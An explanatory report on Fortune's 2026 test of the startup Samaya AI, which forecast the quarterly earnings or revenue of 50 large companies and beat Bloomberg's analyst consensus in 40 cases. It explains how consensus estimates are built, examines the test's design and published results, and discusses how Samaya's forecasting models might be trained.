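# Fortune's test of Samaya AI against Wall Street earnings estimates

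## What is an earnings estimate, and who makes the consensus?

An earnings estimate is a forecast of the profit a company will report for a coming quarter or year. Most estimates quoted in newspapers come from sell-side analysts, who work for banks and brokers and publish forecasts and ratings of companies for investors. Data firms such as Bloomberg and FactSet collect these forecasts and average them for each company. This average is called the consensus, and investors compare a company's results with it when the company reports.

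In *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, the *Fortune* editor Jeff John Roberts (2026) asked Samaya, an AI startup, to forecast the third-quarter results of 50 big companies before they reported. In 40 cases, Samaya came closer to the reported figure than the consensus, which is the average of analysts' estimates. How much this result means depends partly on what the consensus is, and it is less definite than a figure with two decimal places suggests.

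### The quarterly report

Public companies in the United States must file quarterly reports on Form 10-Q. In May 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, proposed letting them report every six months instead (Newsfile, *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies*, 2026), on Form 10-S (SEC, *Semiannual Reporting*, 2026). Investors usually see the main figures first in a news release. The company announces the release date weeks ahead, so forecasters know their deadline. For example, S&P Global (2026), the credit-rating and financial-data company, announced on September 29 that it would release its third-quarter results on October 27 at about 7:15 in the morning.

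The two figures in the release that matter most here are revenue and earnings per share (EPS). Revenue is what the company took in from sales during the period, before costs. EPS is its profit for the period divided by its number of shares. Pham (2026), in *S&P Global (SPGI) Q3 2026 Earnings*, gives both for that October release. Revenue was $3,678 million, up 6.8% on a year earlier. Profit from continuing operations was $1,298 million, which divided by 291.6 million shares gives EPS of $4.45.

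That $4.45 is the GAAP figure, calculated under US generally accepted accounting principles. S&P Global also published an adjusted EPS of $4.58, which leaves out items the company regards as exceptional. The 13-cent difference is the net result of two much larger adjustments in opposite directions. The first removes a gain of $200 million, or $136 million after tax, from the sale of a business in the company's energy division. This lowers EPS by about 47 cents, to about $3.98. The second adds back about 60 cents for charges that spread the price of past acquisitions over several years, severance costs and similar items, which brings EPS to $4.58.

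The company's earnings growth depends on which figure is used. GAAP EPS rose 26% from the year before, while adjusted EPS rose 9%. The news agency report dpa-AFX's *S&P Global Inc. Announces Rise In Q3 Profit* (2026) gave a third figure, $4.25 a share, based on a total profit of $1,240 million. That total includes a loss from Mobility, a business that S&P Global had spun off on the first day of the quarter. These three valid figures for earnings per share span 33 cents. By comparison, the consensus and Samaya's forecast for the parcel carrier UPS differed by three cents in Roberts's test. A forecaster who predicted S&P Global's GAAP figure exactly would still have missed the adjusted figure by 13 cents.

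### How an analyst arrives at a number

The analyst's main tool is a spreadsheet model of the company, which works down from sales to profit per share. In a model of S&P Global, for example, the analyst has to estimate how many bonds companies will sell, because the ratings division earns fees when they do. The index division takes a small percentage of the money in funds that track S&P indices, so its fees rise and fall with the markets. The analyst then applies a profit margin to each division's revenue. By Pham's figures, the adjusted margin was 72% in indices and 36% in market intelligence, the data division. A dollar of sales in indices therefore produced twice as much adjusted profit as a dollar in market intelligence, so an analyst could get total revenue right and profit wrong.

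The analyst subtracts central costs, interest, tax and the portion that belongs to outside partners from the divisions' profits, then divides what is left by the number of shares. Even this last step can introduce an error. S&P Global had 4.2% fewer shares than a year before, so an analyst who forecast adjusted profit perfectly but used last year's share count would have estimated earnings per share about 19 cents too low.

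Much of the raw material for analysts' estimates is specific to the company's industry. FactSet's *At a Glance* lists nine measures for airlines, including the load factor (the share of seats filled) and the number of seats on offer, or capacity. Analysts forecast these too, and airlines sometimes publish their own forecasts. American Airlines, for example, issued or updated its capacity forecast three times during 2018.

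Guidance is a company's public forecast of its own results, and it is probably the most useful single input for an analyst. After its third quarter, S&P Global expected adjusted EPS of $17.70 to $17.95 for 2026, according to SmartArena's *S&P Global v treťom štvrťroku 2026 zvýšil tržby o 7 %* (2026). Only the fourth quarter was still unknown, so this was in effect a range of about 25 cents for that quarter. Analysts' estimates tend to stay close to guidance. FactSet's *F.EstimatesOnDemand* (2015), a manual for users of its data, gives an example in which IBM's guidance for 2014 was $18 a share and the analysts' mean was $17.90. For 2015, the figures were $20 and $19.86.

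Analysts also talk to management, most visibly on the conference call where executives present the results. *The Roles of Data Providers and Analysts* (Bochkay, Markov and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research which found that managers' guidance and presentations on calls influenced which costs and gains analysts left out of earnings.

Analysts who share inputs can still disagree. In another example from FactSet's manual, 30 analysts' forecasts of Microsoft's EPS for the year to June 2015 ranged from $2.47 to $3.15 in August 2014. Forecasts of single lines within the models can vary far more. Visible Alpha's *Investment Analysis Tools and Techniques Archives* describes a revenue line for which the highest forecast was 43% above the consensus and the lowest was 57% below it.

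### From many forecasts to one

There is no official consensus. According to a 2018 industry report cited by Bochkay and colleagues, news feeds were about equally likely to take their headline number from any of four major providers: Bloomberg, FactSet, S&P's Capital IQ and Thomson Reuters. Thomson Reuters's database, I/B/E/S, now belongs to the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG). By LSEG's count, I/B/E/S draws on more than 18,000 analysts at over 950 firms and covers more than 22,000 companies. Zacks, a Chicago research firm, also publishes a consensus that the press often quotes.

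Roberts used Bloomberg's consensus. WU Library's *Forecasts in Bloomberg* (2024), a student manual from a Vienna university, defines Bloomberg's standard EPS consensus as the plain mean of sell-side analysts' estimates of adjusted EPS. The other firms also start from an average but differ in what they include.

Data providers differ first in whose forecasts they include. According to S&P Global's *See market expectations more clearly with standardized global Estimates*, Capital IQ prefers forecasts from institutions to those from one-person firms and does not accept computer-generated estimates, which would presumably exclude a forecaster like Samaya. Providers also use discretion: Bochkay and colleagues report an earlier finding that Thomson Reuters was more likely to drop optimistic forecasts than others, and that this made its consensus more accurate.

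Estimates can also be out of date. One last updated in spring may not reflect what happened in summer. By default, FactSet counts only estimates that it has confirmed in brokers' research within the past 100 days, though for small companies with no recent estimate it uses the latest one. Capital IQ allows 180 days for companies that report quarterly. Most providers also have a rule for sudden news. Zacks removes any estimate that predates a company's guidance and falls outside the guidance range, according to a data sheet from WRDS, the Wharton business school's research data service. I/B/E/S removes old estimates once analysts begin to revise theirs after a profit warning, a merger or a similar event. Stockopedia's *About our estimates data* notes that I/B/E/S keeps the estimates of analysts who had anticipated the event. FactSet's *At a Glance* on its historical data describes a separate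 product that averages only the forecasts analysts made after the last burst of revisions in one direction.

Two analysts who agree about a business may still publish different estimates because they treat exceptional items differently. Capital IQ follows the majority. If eight of ten analysts count the cost of paying staff in shares and two do not, it averages the eight. FactSet also sorts estimates into classes by accounting method, and changes brokers' figures only to convert currencies and units. Zacks adds or removes selected one-off items so that every estimate shows earnings before those items.

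Finally, the consensus depends on the kind of average. A mean reflects the size of every estimate, so one extreme forecast can shift it substantially, while a median is the middle value. FactSet computes both, and for Microsoft in 2014 the mean was $2.74 and the median $2.77. It doesn't always use the same one. FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2025) estimates the earnings of the whole S&P 500 index by adding up medians. LSEG sells a weighted version alongside its ordinary consensus, giving more weight to recent forecasts and to analysts with a good record.

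An invented example shows how much these choices can matter. Five analysts follow a company. Four have updated their EPS forecasts in the past month, to $1.00, $1.02, $1.03 and $1.05. The fifth forecast $1.30 about 150 days ago, before the company's business weakened, and has not updated it since. An outside forecaster predicts $1.04. The company then reports $1.07.

| Method | Consensus | Reported figure minus consensus | Result for the company | Is $1.04 closer than the consensus? |
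|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all five | $1.08 | −$0.01 (−0.9%) | Below | No |
| Median of all five | $1.03 | +$0.04 (+3.9%) | Above | Yes |
| Mean of the four recent ones | $1.025 | +$0.045 (+4.4%) | Above | Yes |

A 100-day limit removes the fifth analyst's forecast, but a 180-day limit does not. If the company had since issued guidance of $1.00 to $1.08, Zacks would have dropped the old forecast regardless of its age, and so would Capital IQ under its own guidance rule. For a large company with 30 analysts and fresh estimates, one old forecast affects the consensus much less, but a few cents often decide these comparisons.

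A company's reported earnings also need adjusting before they can be compared with the consensus. LSEG's *IBES Actuals* describes how I/B/E/S restates the result on the basis that most of the company's analysts use, then compares it with the mean estimate. This is harder when the earnings release contains a charge or gain that no analyst foresaw. Until September 2009, Thomson Reuters waited to see how analysts treated such an item; after that, it excluded the item immediately. Bochkay and colleagues compared releases that contained these surprises with releases that did not, before and after the change. Analysts' forecasts for the next quarter became about 9% more accurate and about 6% less spread out after releases with surprises, relative to those without. This fits the idea that many analysts had adopted the data firm's definition, which would have given the firm some influence over both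 the adjusted result and the consensus.

### Beats, misses and wins

A company beats the consensus when it reports a higher figure and misses when it reports a lower one. The earnings surprise is the reported figure minus the consensus. Providers usually express it as a percentage of the consensus, so the company in the example had a surprise of −0.9% or +4.4%, depending on the provider.

Share prices react to the surprise because they already reflect the profit investors expected. If investors expect a company to earn $1.00 a share and it does, they learn little. If it earns $1.10, they may also have to raise their forecasts for later quarters, and the share price depends on many years of profits. Roberts says shares usually rise after a beat and fall steeply after a miss, although the size of the move varies a good deal. About three in four S&P 500 companies beat the estimate, according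 to the ten-year average in FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2026).

A forecaster wins when its forecast is closer to the reported figure than the consensus is. The company's beat or miss depends instead on which side of the consensus the reported figure falls. A forecaster can win or lose whether the company beats or misses, and Roberts's results include all four combinations.

UPS beat the consensus, with adjusted EPS of $1.67 against $1.62, and Samaya won with a closer forecast of $1.65. The telephone company Verizon missed, reporting revenue of $34.31 billion when analysts expected $34.77 billion. Samaya's forecast of $34.52 billion was also too high, but it was closer and won. The restaurant group Yum Brands earned $1.56 a share, above the consensus of $1.49, while Samaya forecast $1.42 and lost. Amazon missed on revenue, and Samaya lost there as well. S&P Global beat the consensus, as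 BFM Bourse's *S&P Global relève ses objectifs et pourrait se séparer de Capital IQ* reported, but the analysts were still closer than Samaya.

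## What did Fortune test, and what were the results?

In October 2026, Samaya approached Roberts, *Fortune*'s finance and crypto editor, and claimed that it could predict companies' results more accurately than analysts. The startup's clients include banks and hedge funds, and it raised $43 million from investors in 2025. Roberts asked for proof. In a follow-up article, *Why companies' earnings always seem to 'beat' consensus estimates*, Roberts (2026) says he put the challenge to Samaya's chief executive, Maithra Raghu, and she accepted.

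The idea for the test came from Samaya, which stood to gain from it. A startup whose private trials had gone badly would have been unlikely to contact a journalist, so Roberts was not testing an AI forecaster picked at random. That doesn't make Samaya's forecasts any less accurate.

### How the test worked

*Fortune* and Samaya together chose 50 big companies that were due to report earnings between October 26 and November 5, among them Coca-Cola and the used-car dealer Carvana. The companies came from ten sectors, including health care, energy and IT.

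Samaya supplied one forecast for each company, of either EPS or revenue, at least a day before its earnings release. A spreadsheet listed the forecasts beside Bloomberg's consensus, and the reported figures were added as they came out.

Samaya won if its forecast was closer than the consensus to the company's reported earnings. Its forecast therefore had to differ from the consensus in the right direction, and by less than twice the actual surprise. For example, if the consensus is $1.00 and the company reports $1.05, the surprise is five cents, and only a forecast between $1.00 and $1.10 wins. Forecasts of $1.01 and $1.09 would both win, although neither is especially good. A forecaster who has the direction right can win more easily when the surprise is bigger.

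The best feature of the design is that Samaya had to make its forecasts before the results were public, so its model could not have read those results. Many claims about forecasting methods are based on backtests, which are trials on past quarters. Backtests are prone to look-ahead bias, which occurs when the method has had access to information from after the forecast date. For example, a language model tested on an old quarter may have read the results during its training.

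The choice between EPS and revenue mattered because a company can beat estimates on one and miss on the other. Verizon (2026) published its results on Monday, October 26, the first day of the window, and raised its guidance for the third quarter in a row. Baystreet.ca's *Verizon Posts Strong Financial Results And Lifts Guidance* reported earnings of $1.31 a share against a forecast of $1.27, while StockStory's *Verizon (NYSE:VZ) misses Q3 2026 revenue estimates* (2026) reported that revenue fell short. The test used revenue, and Samaya won. To beat the $1.27 consensus on EPS, Samaya would have needed a forecast between $1.27 and $1.35, but *Fortune* published no Samaya forecast of Verizon's EPS.

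Yum Brands' revenue of $2.05 billion matched the estimate in an LSEG survey of analysts, according to EconoTimes' *Taco Bell Same-Store Sales Fall 4% as Yum! Brands Beats Earnings Forecast* (2026). If the test had used revenue, Samaya could hardly have done better than a tie, at least with figures rounded to $10 million. The test used earnings per share (EPS) instead, and Samaya lost even though the analysts' estimate was off by seven cents.

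Roberts says that Samaya forecast the most important metric for each company. This is sensible, since investors watch different figures at different companies. But choosing the metric takes judgment in every case, and Verizon's mixed results show that the choice can decide whether the analysts look good or bad.

### The score

Samaya won the first four cases. The analysts won the next two, on S&P Global and PayPal. Samaya then won 36 of the remaining 44, for a total of 40 out of 50, or 80%.

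The test counted each company once, whatever the margin. Roberts writes that Samaya won most of its 40 cases "by a considerable margin", but he doesn't give an average. A forecaster could beat the consensus in 40 of 50 cases and still have a larger average error, if its error were one percentage point smaller in each win and five points larger in each loss. Nothing suggests that this happened to Samaya, but an investor who uses the forecasts to trade would care about the size of the errors at least as much as the number of wins.

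It is also unclear how ties were counted. EPS forecasts are usually in whole cents, and a good forecaster will often match the consensus for a large company or come within a cent of it. Roberts says Samaya was more accurate in 40 cases, so some of the other ten may have been ties, which would make Samaya's record slightly better than 40 wins and ten losses.

### The five published cases

Roberts gives the forecast, the consensus and the reported figure for five companies. The errors below are percentages of the reported figure.

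| Company and figure | Samaya | Consensus | Reported | Samaya's error | Consensus error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, revenue | $34.52bn | $34.77bn | $34.31bn | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| UPS, adjusted EPS | $1.65 | $1.62 | $1.67 | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Palantir, revenue | $2.30bn | $2.18bn | $2.31bn | 0.4% | 5.6% |
| Permian Resources, EPS | $0.69 | $0.625 | $0.69 | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| Yum Brands, EPS | $1.42 | $1.49 | $1.56 | 9.0% | 4.5% |
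| Mean | | | | 2.2% | 4.8% |

On average, Samaya's error was less than half the consensus's. Yum Brands accounts for 80% of Samaya's total error. Without it, Samaya's mean error falls to 0.6%, while the consensus's stays at 4.8%.

Samaya's forecast for Palantir, a software company, was within about $10 million of the actual figure, while the analysts' average was $130 million too low. For Permian Resources, an energy company, Samaya forecast earnings per share to the cent, while the consensus was more than six cents too low.

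But these averages aren't a reliable guide to the other 45 companies, because Roberts chose these five for an article. He presents Palantir and Permian Resources as notable wins and Yum Brands as the most notable miss, and he uses Verizon and UPS to illustrate the first results. With 40 wins to choose from, he would naturally mention the exact hit, so the typical win was probably less striking than Palantir or Permian Resources. The typical loss was probably less severe than Yum Brands.

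The averages also combine revenue forecasts with EPS forecasts, which are harder to get right. Profit is the difference between large sales and large costs, so a small error in either can cause a large error in profit. UPS had revenue of $22.9 billion in the quarter and an adjusted operating profit of $2.1 billion. If revenue had been 1% higher and costs the same, operating profit would have been about 11% higher. In practice, costs rise with sales, which reduces the effect, but UPS still exceeded the consensus by more on EPS (over 4%) than on revenue (2.8%), based on figures in SmartArena's *UPS* (2026). A 1% error is therefore a better result for an EPS forecast than for a revenue forecast, and the size of any average depends on its mix of the two.

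Roberts gives UPS's adjusted EPS as $1.67, which appears to be wrong, or at least differs from what the company announced. Post & Parcel's *UPS Q3 reveals "premium growth and greater network efficiency"* (2026) reproduces the text of the company's release, which gives $1.69. The 32-cent difference from GAAP EPS of $1.37 comes from restructuring costs and a write-down in the supply-chain business, less a gain on the sale of aircraft assets. Reuters' *UPS raises annual forecasts as higher-margin parcels drive quarterly profit beat* (2026) also gives $1.69, and SmartArena compares that figure with a consensus of $1.62, the same one that Roberts used. The $1.67 may be a slip, or Bloomberg may have restated the result to match the basis of the analysts' estimates, as I/B/E/S does.

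Samaya wins with either figure. With $1.69, its error on UPS doubles to 2.4%, the consensus error rises to 4.1%, and the five-company mean errors become 2.5% and 5.0%. However, Samaya's UPS forecast was only three cents from the consensus, so a two-cent discrepancy could have changed the winner if the result had been close to their midpoint, $1.635. If Samaya's forecasts for other companies in the spreadsheet were as close to the consensus, a few of the 50 results may depend on which version of the reported figure Roberts used.

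The Yum Brands figures are sound, but the $1.56 that Roberts calls the company's actual EPS is its adjusted EPS. dpa-AFX's *Yum! Brands Inc. Announces Climb In Q3 Income* (2026) reports GAAP EPS of $5.92 on a profit of $1.623 billion. Yum had completed its sale of Pizza Hut, which probably explains most of the difference between the two figures. Samaya's forecast of $1.42 makes sense only as a forecast of adjusted EPS, and the scoring treated it as one.

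The consensus for Yum also depended on the data firm. EconoTimes reports an LSEG estimate of $1.49, the same as the Bloomberg figure in the test, while *Yum! Brands (NYSE:YUM) Posts Earnings Results, Beats Expectations By $0.09 EPS* (Jones, 2026) gives a Zacks estimate of $1.47. Samaya's estimate was off by 14 cents, so it was less accurate than both. But the two-cent difference between data firms is as large as the discrepancy over UPS, and it would matter in a closer case.

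### Where the analysts were closer

Roberts names five of the companies on which Samaya lost: S&P Global, PayPal, Yum Brands, Amazon and Google. For Yum Brands, Samaya predicted the wrong direction.

The results for Amazon and Google are harder to interpret. Roberts says that both companies missed on revenue and that Samaya forecast the size of the shortfalls less accurately than the analysts did. Samaya may have forecast more revenue than the analysts, getting the direction wrong again, or it may have correctly forecast a shortfall but made it more than twice as large as the real one. Roberts's wording fits the second reading better, but he gives no figures for either company. An investor who followed Samaya's forecasts would have bet correctly only if the second reading is right.

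Raghu explained the losses by telling Roberts that the consensus was typically more accurate for very big companies that attract a lot of private research, most of which was not in Samaya's training material. Analysts at banks and brokers can use notes, surveys and industry data that only clients see, whereas Samaya relied on public sources such as filings and news reports. She said Samaya would probably add analysts' notes in future, though she worries that they could bias the model.

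This is plausible for Amazon and Google, which are among the world's largest companies. The other named cases fit less well. Yum Brands had revenue of $2.05 billion in the quarter, about a seventeenth of Verizon's and an eleventh of UPS's, yet Samaya lost on Yum and won on Verizon and UPS. S&P Global, with revenue of $3.68 billion, is also far smaller than either. These cases show that size alone can't account for the losses, but they don't refute Raghu, because she said "typically" and revenue is only a rough guide to how much research a company attracts.

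Samaya could also lose more often on heavily covered companies because the consensus is harder to beat, even if it had access to every note the analysts had. When many analysts follow a company, their individual errors partly cancel out in the average, so the consensus tends to be more accurate. The gap between the consensus and actual earnings is then smaller, which gives a rival forecast a narrower range in which it can win. Analysts' notes should help Samaya if it lacks information, but they may not help much if the consensus for these companies is hard to improve on.

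In his follow-up article, Roberts writes that Samaya's success is "not surprising", because an AI model isn't subject to peer pressure and executives can't influence it with friendly phone calls or gloomy briefings. Companies often want analysts' estimates to be low enough to beat, so if Roberts is right, the consensus should be too low and Samaya should win by forecasting higher. That happened at UPS, Palantir and Permian Resources. At Verizon, however, the consensus was too high, and Samaya won by forecasting less revenue than the analysts.

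The test couldn't establish the cause because it recorded forecasts and results, not how Samaya arrived at its forecasts. Executives can still influence Samaya through the filings, news reports and interview transcripts it takes in, since a cautious chief executive will sound cautious in those too. But Samaya doesn't have private conversations with executives, and it may also avoid analysts' tendency to stay close to their colleagues' estimates.

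### What Fortune did not publish

Roberts gives the outcomes for nine companies: four of the 40 wins and five of the ten other cases. *Fortune* did not publish the full spreadsheet, which would show the outcomes for the other 41. With it, anyone could calculate the average errors, count the ties and check the reported figures against the companies' own releases. Adding the number of analysts who follow each company would also allow a direct test of Raghu's explanation.

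Roberts doesn't say how many of the forecasts were for EPS and how many for revenue, or who chose between them for each company. If Samaya helped choose, it could have favored the figures its method predicts best, even without intending to mislead. It could also have favored companies in industries where its model does well, because it drew up the list of companies with *Fortune*. An outsider could have removed this doubt by picking the companies at random and using a fixed rule to choose between EPS and revenue.

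Roberts also doesn't give a date for Bloomberg's consensus, though Samaya had to deliver each forecast at least a day before the release. The date matters because analysts revise their estimates as a release approaches. If the consensus dated from when the list was drawn up and Samaya forecast a week later, Samaya had an extra week of news. The analysts had the advantage if Samaya delivered all its forecasts at the start and the consensus was taken the evening before each release.

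It would also help to know whether Samaya's model used the consensus as an input. Consensus estimates are easy to find before an earnings release, and a forecaster who starts from one only has to decide which way to adjust it and by how much. That is a legitimate way to forecast, and an investor would not mind, but the 40 wins would then measure an ability to spot errors in other people's estimates rather than an ability to work out a company's profit. Whether the model used the consensus also bears on whether a simple rule could have done as well.

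*Fortune* published its account on November 19, two weeks after the last company in the test reported, so readers must rely on Roberts's account that the forecasts arrived before the results. There is little reason to doubt him, since he set the challenge and followed the results as they came in. He also acknowledges the main limitation, calling the experiment "a small sample over a single earnings period". All 50 companies reported on roughly the same three months, in the same economy. If analysts were generally too pessimistic about that quarter, a forecaster could have beaten them on many of the 50 companies just by being slightly more optimistic.

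## How does Samaya make its forecasts?

Samaya has not published its method for forecasting earnings. Its research blog covers search, grading long answers and using software tools, but no post explains the method. The evidence about the method consists of a few remarks by Raghu, a sentence on the company's website and other groups' research on training language models to forecast.

### The company and its product

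Kahn (2025) reports in *Samaya AI, startup building AI for financial services, raises $43.5 million* that researchers from Google, Meta, Amazon and the Allen Institute for AI founded Samaya in 2022. Raghu came from Google Brain and her co-founder, Fabio Petroni, from Meta AI, according to Samaya AI's *Samaya's Vision*. The venture capital firm New Enterprise Associates led the 2025 funding round. The other investors included Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist; David Siegel, who co-founded the hedge fund Two Sigma; and Marty Chavez, a former technology executive at Goldman Sachs.

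The founders bet that specialized models would serve financial firms better than one large general model. Raghu told Kahn that Samaya's first product used many small language models, each handling part of a task, with some checking the others' output for invented facts.

Investment firms connect Samaya's research assistant to their own memos, the broker research they receive and data services such as FactSet and LSEG, alongside public filings and call transcripts. Analysts can then ask what changed in a company's quarter, or how its valuation compares with its competitors', and get an answer with links to the source passages. Samaya's best-known client is Morgan Stanley, one of the banks whose analysts produce the consensus. Its Institutional Securities Group uses the assistant partly to search the bank's own research library.

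In 2025, Samaya also introduced Causal World Models, a system that maps causes and effects in the economy and reasons from the map. In a trial, it modeled how the Trump administration's proposed tariffs would affect different industries. Such a system could help forecast earnings, since tariffs raise some companies' costs, but Samaya has not said whether it used the system in its forecasts for *Fortune*.

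### FrontierFinance

Samaya has published much more about how well its system does research. On July 29, 2026, it announced FrontierFinance, a benchmark for AI systems that do investors' work (Samaya AI, 2026). Finance experts, including former analysts, wrote its 220 questions and 11,543 criteria for marking the answers (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, *FrontierFinance*, 2026). An easy question asks what EPS guidance Delta gave on its latest earnings call. One of the hardest asks for a screen of large biotech companies, a ranking by how much analysts' price targets differ, and a breakdown of the top company's share-price swings. Three language models vote on whether an answer meets each criterion, and the score is the average share of criteria met.

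At launch, Samaya AI's *FrontierFinance* reported a score of 50.8% for the company's own system and 49.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with a standard set of finance tools. Samaya's system cost about a quarter as much. By August, Zhang and colleagues had a version of Samaya's system that scored 56.0%. The comparison now on Samaya AI's website, which uses results from before October, shows a "Legacy Samaya System" on par with the newer Claude Fable 5.1 at 74% lower model cost. The word "legacy" implies that there is a newer system, but Samaya has not said which one made the forecasts for *Fortune*.

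These scores don't measure forecasting. Zhang and colleagues left out prediction questions because a system with web access might find the outcomes online. About 74% of the criteria test whether an answer contains particular facts, and a system could find every relevant fact about UPS and still forecast its profit badly.

Even as a measure of research, the benchmark has problems. The Agentic Analyst's *Finance AI benchmarks are misleading*, by a former hedge fund analyst who competes with Samaya, reports errors in 163 of the 220 answer keys. One question asks for Molson Coors's sales volumes, but its key mostly covers net sales. The author then had two AI models check 73 of the faulted keys and 20 that had seemed sound, without telling them which were which. Both models found problems in 67 of the 73 and in five of the 20, though they disagreed widely about how many of the faults were serious.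 The published scores also come from single runs, so a lead of 1.6 points could be noise. And Samaya kept about 4,300 similar questions for developing its own system, an advantage the other models didn't have.

On the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 33.0% with ordinary web search and 45.0% with the finance tools, which let it search filings and prices properly. Better search tools could also improve a forecaster without any change to the model itself.

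### Training a model to forecast

When Raghu explained Samaya's losses to Roberts, she described its public sources as training material. This suggests that Samaya trained a model on filings, news reports and interview transcripts, in addition to any it looked up for each forecast. On its website, the company says it wants to "improve models at predictive tasks, such as forecasting company earnings, through post-training", which is further training to make a language model better at chosen tasks after it has learned from general text. The company says this when introducing a research note on what models retain about past earnings, and it doesn't say there how far it has got.

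Other researchers have published how this kind of training works. It begins with a large set of past questions whose answers are now known, such as what adjusted EPS UPS would report for the third quarter of 2023. To answer that question, the model may use only documents from before UPS released its results. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that each name a stock, a date and a period of between one and 126 trading days. The model can look up prices and search about 2.1 million news articles, but only up to that date. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 2,100 settled questions from Polymarket, a betting site for future events, and filters the web in a similar way.

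Filtering documents doesn't remove look-ahead bias. *The Memorization Problem* (2025) shows that language models can recall exact economic figures from their training data. A model that recalls UPS's 2023 profit would get a high reward, but that recall wouldn't help it forecast next quarter's profit.

Next, Samaya may train the model on worked examples. Guo and colleagues gave a "teacher" model the outcomes and had it write 4,420 examples, each a series of searches and arguments leading to a forecast. They threw out 512 that gave away information from the future and 277 with bad reasoning, then trained the model to imitate the rest. Without this stage, the later stages raised the smaller of their two models from 24.0 points out of 100 to only 25.3.

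The model then makes its own forecasts, and a formula turns each one into a reward. Guo and colleagues gave no reward if the forecast was in the wrong direction. If the direction was right, the reward was twice the smaller of the forecast and actual moves, divided by the sum of the two. When a stock rose 5%, a forecast of +3% earned 2 × 3 / (3 + 5), or 75 points out of 100, and a forecast of +0.5% earned 18.

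The same formula would work for earnings, with the consensus as the starting point. Samaya forecast UPS's adjusted EPS at three cents above the consensus, and the company reported five cents above it, by Roberts's figures. That forecast would earn 75 points. For Yum Brands, Samaya's forecast was seven cents below the consensus and the company reported seven cents above it, so the reward would be zero. A simpler formula would subtract the error in cents. For yes-or-no questions, Afifi and colleagues used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A 70% forecast has a penalty of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

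Finally, the training program adjusts the model so that whatever preceded a high reward becomes more likely. Suppose the model answers the UPS question three times, with estimates of $1.60, $1.65 and $1.72, and the company reports $1.67. The second estimate is closest, so the program makes the searches and reasoning behind it slightly more likely in future. That attempt may have been lucky, so the method needs many repetitions. Over thousands of questions, luck should average out and sound habits should earn higher rewards.

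A single number at the end also gives little information about which step helped. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as a central difficulty. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the model scored 40.7 points after the worked examples, and comparing whole attempts raised that only to 41.4. The score reached 47.0 when they used a second model to estimate the forecast's likely success after each step, so that the program could credit individual steps.

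After training, their larger model scored 54.7 points, up from 27.4. The best general model they tried, GLM-5.3, scored 52.4. About four-fifths of the gain came from better estimates of how far a price would move, and much less from predicting the direction. Before training, the model's predicted moves were typically less than a fifth the size of the real ones. An earnings forecaster that underestimated changes this much would stay close to its starting number.

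These scores overstate how well the method works, because Guo and colleagues kept only questions where the evidence at the time pointed toward what later happened. On all 412 candidate questions from the latest period, the larger model scored 35.2, a simple rule that extends recent price trends scored 28.3, and the smaller model scored 25.9. Afifi and colleagues improved even less on existing models. They averaged a penalty of 0.254 on 265 questions, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, though at about a twentieth of the cost.

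Earnings are in some ways better suited to this training than share prices. Five hundred companies reporting quarterly for ten years provide 20,000 numerical outcomes, and profits are steadier than share prices.

Samaya has confirmed very little of this procedure. It has said what kinds of public documents it used, and that it wants to use post-training for earnings. It has not said whether the model in *Fortune*'s test was trained to forecast past quarters, what reward it used if so, or how it handled outcomes the model had already learned. Samaya does have relevant experience. A 2024 paper among its publications describes small models trained to forecast how negotiations would end, which did as well as models ten times their size.

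It is also possible that post-training contributed little or nothing to the 40 wins. According to *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, a Thinking Machines post written by the forecasting startup Mantic, the most successful approach in forecasting tournaments had been an off-the-shelf model with specialized software for gathering information. Samaya has spent years building such software for finance.

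### Did the model see the consensus?

Samaya's model could have started from the consensus even if nobody gave it Bloomberg's figures. News stories published before an earnings release usually quote the analysts' number, and companies often give guidance in their own press releases and interviews. Roberts doesn't say whether Samaya removed such passages.

Removing the estimates would take some effort. Samaya could delete every sentence that contains one, but a headline about investors expecting a strong quarter from Palantir would still convey much of the same information. Samaya would also be working against the purpose of its product, since finding a company's guidance is one of the easy tasks in its own benchmark.

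The five published forecasts show that the model didn't simply copy the consensus. Samaya's forecast was below the consensus by 0.7% for Verizon and 4.7% for Yum Brands, and above it by 1.9% for UPS, 5.5% for Palantir and 10.4% for Permian Resources. Samaya was exactly right about Permian Resources, but for each of the other four companies, its forecast and the consensus were either both too high or both too low.

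One would expect this from a forecaster who starts at the consensus and adjusts it, but also from two independent forecasters when something happens that neither foresaw, such as an unusually good month for parcels. Five cases are too few to tell which explanation is right. Samaya could find out by running the same forecasts with and without the documents that mention estimates or guidance.

Training can also make a model dependent on analysts' estimates. *DualCast* (2026), a system for forecasting financial prices, makes a quick numerical forecast and then a slower, reasoned one. In training, the slower forecast is rewarded for accuracy only if it improves on the quick one. An AI company that wanted to do well against analysts could replace the quick forecast with the analysts' consensus. Its model would then learn where analysts tend to go wrong, but might be of little use for forecasting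 a company that no analyst follows.

### Why analysts' notes might make the model worse

Raghu worries that adding analysts' notes to the training data would teach the model the analysts' desire for consensus along with their knowledge. The head of research at Zacks gave this worry some support when he told Roberts that analysts with a strong view of a company's quarter typically move their forecast closer to everyone else's.

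How much this matters depends on how Samaya uses the notes. If the model learns by imitating them, it gets better at producing the number an analyst would publish, including any adjustment toward colleagues' numbers. Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* describes models that learn from investors' labels, for instance on whether a central bank document signals a change in interest rates. A good model for those tasks is one that agrees with the investors. But earnings forecasts can be checked against what the company later reports, so agreement with analysts is a poor substitute for accuracy.

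If the model is rewarded for predicting reported earnings instead, the notes are just more evidence. Suppose analysts' estimates for a company are usually 3% too low. A model that adds 3% will get a higher reward than one that repeats them, so training should teach it to correct the bias. Estimates are a tempting target because analysts revise them all the time, while a company reports earnings only four times a year. The survey of forecasting agents describes the same trade-off with market prices, which offer many more training targets than final outcomes do but may reflect traders following one another.

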